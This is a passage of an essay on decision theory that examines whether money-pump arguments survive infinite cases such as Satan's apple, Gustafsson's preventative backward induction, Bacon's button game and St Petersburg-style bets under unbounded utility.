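*Transfinitely Transitive Value* (Kowalczyk 2021) extends transitivity and acyclicity to infinite sequences in population ethics, and uses the extended principles to argue that adding good lives is better and adding bad lives is worse. A rule against infinite chains of improvement that lead back to their start would rule out preferences like Eve's, but it seems wrong to blame her preferences for a jump that God created. God's penalty depends on whether the number of pieces is finite, and anyone who minds being expelled will value the plans accordingly.

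### Can deliberation save Eve?

Another way to defend premise 1 is to argue that Eve chose badly in taking every piece because she could have bound herself. Meacham objected that this gives her options that the original problem lacks. A rule based on this argument also wouldn't apply to agents who can't bind themselves.

Another proposal uses models by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which an agent's expectations about its own acts change as it deliberates. In these models, Eve starts with some probability of taking each piece, uses these probabilities to compare taking with refusing, shifts them towards the better act, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing.

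This has the best chance of working in a simpler version of the puzzle, where a refusal ends the offers and God expels Eve only if she takes every piece. Let qₙ be the probability that she would take piece n if she had taken all the earlier ones. After taking piece n, her chance of taking all the rest is

qₙ₊₁ × qₙ₊₂ × qₙ₊₃ × …

If none of the factors is zero, this product is above zero exactly when the doubts, 1 − qₙ, have a finite total.

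If the doubts, 1 − qₙ, add up to infinity, Eve is certain that she will stop somewhere, so every piece looks worth taking and the probabilities rise. If they have a finite sum and no qₙ is zero, her chance of taking all the remaining pieces approaches 1 as she goes on. From some piece onwards she does better to refuse, so the probabilities of taking those pieces fall. The process can settle only where every qₙ is 0 or 1, because the usual rule for adjusting the probabilities never changes a certainty.

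None of these resting points is stable under every small doubt, even those that look sensible, such as being certain to take ten pieces and refuse the eleventh. If infinitely many of the probabilities are 0, a slight chance of taking those pieces still leaves Eve certain to stop, so taking them looks better and the probabilities rise. Otherwise, all the probabilities are 1 after a certain point. Tiny doubts that shrink fast enough from one piece to the next then leave her almost certain to take all the remaining pieces, so refusing looks better and the probabilities fall.

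Eve might also learn from her own behaviour. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that she will take every piece. If she doesn't, she expects to stop after one piece with probability 1/2, after two with probability 1/4, and so on. Stopping after two pieces gives her a utility of 0.75. If she takes a third, the chance that she will take them all rises to 3.9 per cent, and her expected utility is only 0.53. She should therefore stop at two. But if she works this out in advance, she knows she won't take the whole apple, so the third piece becomes attractive again.

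Deliberation helps even less in the original version, where the offers continue after a refusal, because Satan's dominance argument applies whatever she expects to do next.

The philosophers who compare Eve with an agent with cyclic preferences conclude that if solutions such as binding and deliberation fail, her case shows that money-pump arguments are invalid. This seems correct for any argument that treats every loss of this kind as proof of irrational preferences, but a narrower argument, confined to finite series, might still succeed.

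### Gustafsson's reply

Gustafsson denies premise 2. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, he argues that agents who satisfy expected utility theory avoid exploitation even in infinite series, if they use foresight. Suppose an agent holds A, and an exploiter offers to add $1, then to raise this to $2, then to $3, and so on. If the agent refuses an offer, the series ends and the agent keeps what it has. If it accepts every offer, it must give back all the money and pay an extra $2.

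There is no last offer here from which backward induction could start, so Gustafsson assumes that accepting every offer is rational and derives a contradiction. Suppose first that rationality requires the agent to accept every offer. At the opening offer, the agent predicts that it would accept all the later ones, so its choice is between keeping A and losing $2, and it should refuse. This contradicts the assumption, so rationality can't require accepting them all.

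Accepting every offer might still be rationally permitted. To exclude this, Gustafsson uses a stronger rule called preventative backward induction, which forbids choosing X over Y if some rationally permitted way of continuing from X ends in something worse than every permitted outcome of Y. If accepting every offer were permitted, accepting the opening offer could lead, through permitted choices, to a $2 loss, while refusing it would always leave the agent with A. Accepting the opening offer would therefore be irrational, which again contradicts the assumption.

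It doesn't follow that the agent should always end such a series at the first opportunity. If the exploiter begins by offering to go away for $1, an agent that ended the series there would lose a dollar it could have kept.

Gustafsson sketches what the agent should do instead. It should consider possible reasons for acting, discard any that it would no longer find convincing at the later choices they lead to, and act on the remaining reason with the best prospect. The agent would discard a plan to stop at $17, because nothing is special about $17 and by then $18 is on offer. Refusing to pay for what one could keep for free remains convincing, so the agent declines to pay the exploiter to leave, turns down the first free dollar, and goes home with A.

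That advice is strange for someone who could have left with a million dollars. Gustafsson points out that every agent forgoes some sure gain in this series, whatever it does. He therefore treats only exploitation as a sign of irrationality, since otherwise his method would imply that anyone who prefers more money to less is irrational. Bales objected to giving the agent's starting point this much importance. But the two proofs don't depend on the advice, and they seem sound for the series Gustafsson describes.

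However, they don't cover every infinite series, because they need a refusal to end the offers. Suppose the exploiter offers 50 cents, then 25 cents, then 12.5 cents and so on, whether or not the agent accepts, and demands $10 if it accepts infinitely many offers. This is a version of the Satan's apple problem that uses money. If the agent will accept all the later offers whatever it does now, it loses $9 by accepting the first offer and $9.50 by refusing it, so it accepts.

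This case involves no contradiction. Preventative backward induction doesn't forbid accepting either, because refusing leads to an even larger loss. An agent with foresight ends up $9 poorer than if it had refused every offer, so the case does not refute premise 2. Gustafsson could say that a policy of refusing everything would remain convincing throughout, but he also holds that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. At every offer, the agent does better by accepting, given what it will do later.

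### When some mistake is unavoidable

Andrew Bacon has argued that an agent can be able to respond rationally at any given point of an infinite sequence but unable to do so at all of them. One example is a game in which an agent may press a button one minute after noon, half a minute after, a quarter of a minute after and so on, so there is no first opportunity. Pressing pays $1 if the agent has never pressed before and costs $1 if it has.

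An agent that remembers what it has done always knows the right choice, which is to press if it has never pressed before and to decline otherwise. But it can't choose correctly every time. Suppose it did. If it ever pressed, it can't have pressed before, so it must have declined at the previous opportunity. It hadn't pressed before then either, so declining was a mistake. It therefore never presses, but then every choice to decline is a mistake.

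The button game is a problem for Gustafsson's principle that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force a mistake in some possible situation. Anyone who prefers gaining a dollar to losing one must make a mistake in this game, so the principle implies that this preference is irrational.

One could deny that a series with no beginning is possible. Otherwise, the natural response is to limit the principle to finitely many choices. This limit is reasonable because an agent with finitely many choices, each between finitely many options with well-defined expected utilities, can always work back from the end to find a plan in which every choice is rational. An infinite series may contain no such plan, even for an agent with faultless preferences, so a mistake there may be due to the series rather than the agent's preferences.

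This limit is much narrower than excluding infinite cases from decision theory, which Arntzenius and colleagues call a "craven line of retreat" and would do only as a last resort. A defender of money-pump arguments can agree that decision theory should cover Eve's and Bill's choices, and claim only that their losses are not evidence against their preferences.

### Few trades, infinitely many outcomes

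The table shows which cases remain if money-pump arguments may use only finitely many choices.

| Case | Choices | Possible outcomes | Does the case remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront pump against cyclic preferences | At most 3 | Finitely many | Yes |
| Ivan's bets | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | No |
| Satan's apple | Infinitely many | Infinitely many | No |
| Lin's St Petersburg tickets | At most 2 | Infinitely many | Yes |

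Lin's pump remains because the reason for setting Ivan and Satan aside does not apply to it. Her first ticket could turn out to have any of infinitely many values, but whichever value it has, she reaches her last decision after at most two choices. Backward induction can therefore start from that decision, and it leads her to pay $50 to avoid learning what her ticket is worth.

A pump of this kind can work without large payoffs. The archangel Gabriel, who considers every planet equally likely to be God's choice, can lose on two small bets. He thinks the chosen planet is as likely to have an odd number as an even one. Satan first offers him a bet that wins $6 if the number is odd and loses $5 if it is even. Gabriel expects to gain 50 cents, so he accepts.

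Satan then divides the planets into groups of three, as Arntzenius and colleagues describe. The first group contains planets 1, 2 and 4, the second 3, 6 and 8, the third 5, 10 and 12, and so on. Each group has one odd number and two even ones. Satan tells Gabriel which group contains the chosen planet. Whichever group it is, Gabriel now thinks the number has a two-thirds chance of being even, so he accepts a second bet that wins $4 if the number is even and loses $7 if it is odd. He expects to gain about 33 cents from this bet, but the two bets together lose $1 whatever the number is.

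Gabriel's trouble comes from his probabilities, which countable additivity would exclude. Lin's probabilities satisfy that rule, so the defender of unbounded utility needs another reason to exclude her case.

A possible source is *A principle about infinite sequences of decisions* (Pruss 2022), which tries to identify when an agent should maximise expected utility at every step. Pruss requires each choice to be between finitely many sets of bets that are fixed in advance and have well-defined utility. The events that settle one choice must be independent of all the other events and decisions, and the overall outcome must be the sum of the separate outcomes.

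Satan's apple doesn't meet these conditions, because the penalty doesn't belong to any single piece. Ivan's bets don't meet them either, because the same toss can settle two bets. Lin's ticket has no finite expected utility, so her case arguably falls outside the principle too. The defender might then propose that losses count against an agent's preferences only if Pruss's conditions hold.

This would exclude too much, because a rule that protected Lin in this way would also protect the candidate. The upfront pump breaks the conditions too, since the candidate ends up with one contract instead of a sum of separate gains, and the contracts have no utilities under cyclic preferences.

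It would also fail to protect every agent with unbounded utility. Pruss says that a paradox of his own about unbounded utility violates the principle, and an example is easy to construct. Suppose bet n costs $1 and pays 2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars with probability 1/2ⁿ, independently of the others. Each bet has an expected profit of $1. But the expected number of wins in the entire series is

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1

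With probability 1, someone who takes every bet wins only finitely often and pays $1 infinitely often, so their debt grows without limit. Independent favourable bets can't add up to a certain loss if there is a fixed limit on what any single bet can win or lose. Pruss suspects that violating the principle is significant but can't say exactly why, and he admits that such a complicated principle may seem ad hoc.

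The simplest way to exclude Lin's case is to consider only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, as Gustafsson does in deriving expected utility theory. This restriction is a reasonable starting point but hard to justify as a permanent limit on money-pump arguments. As Russell and Isaacs argued, questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. An agent with bounded utility and countably additive probabilities can also face infinitely many outcomes without falling for a pump like Lin's, so infinitely many outcomes are not enough to cause the loss. There seems to be little reason, then, to excuse an agent with unbounded utility from a test that a bounded agent can pass.
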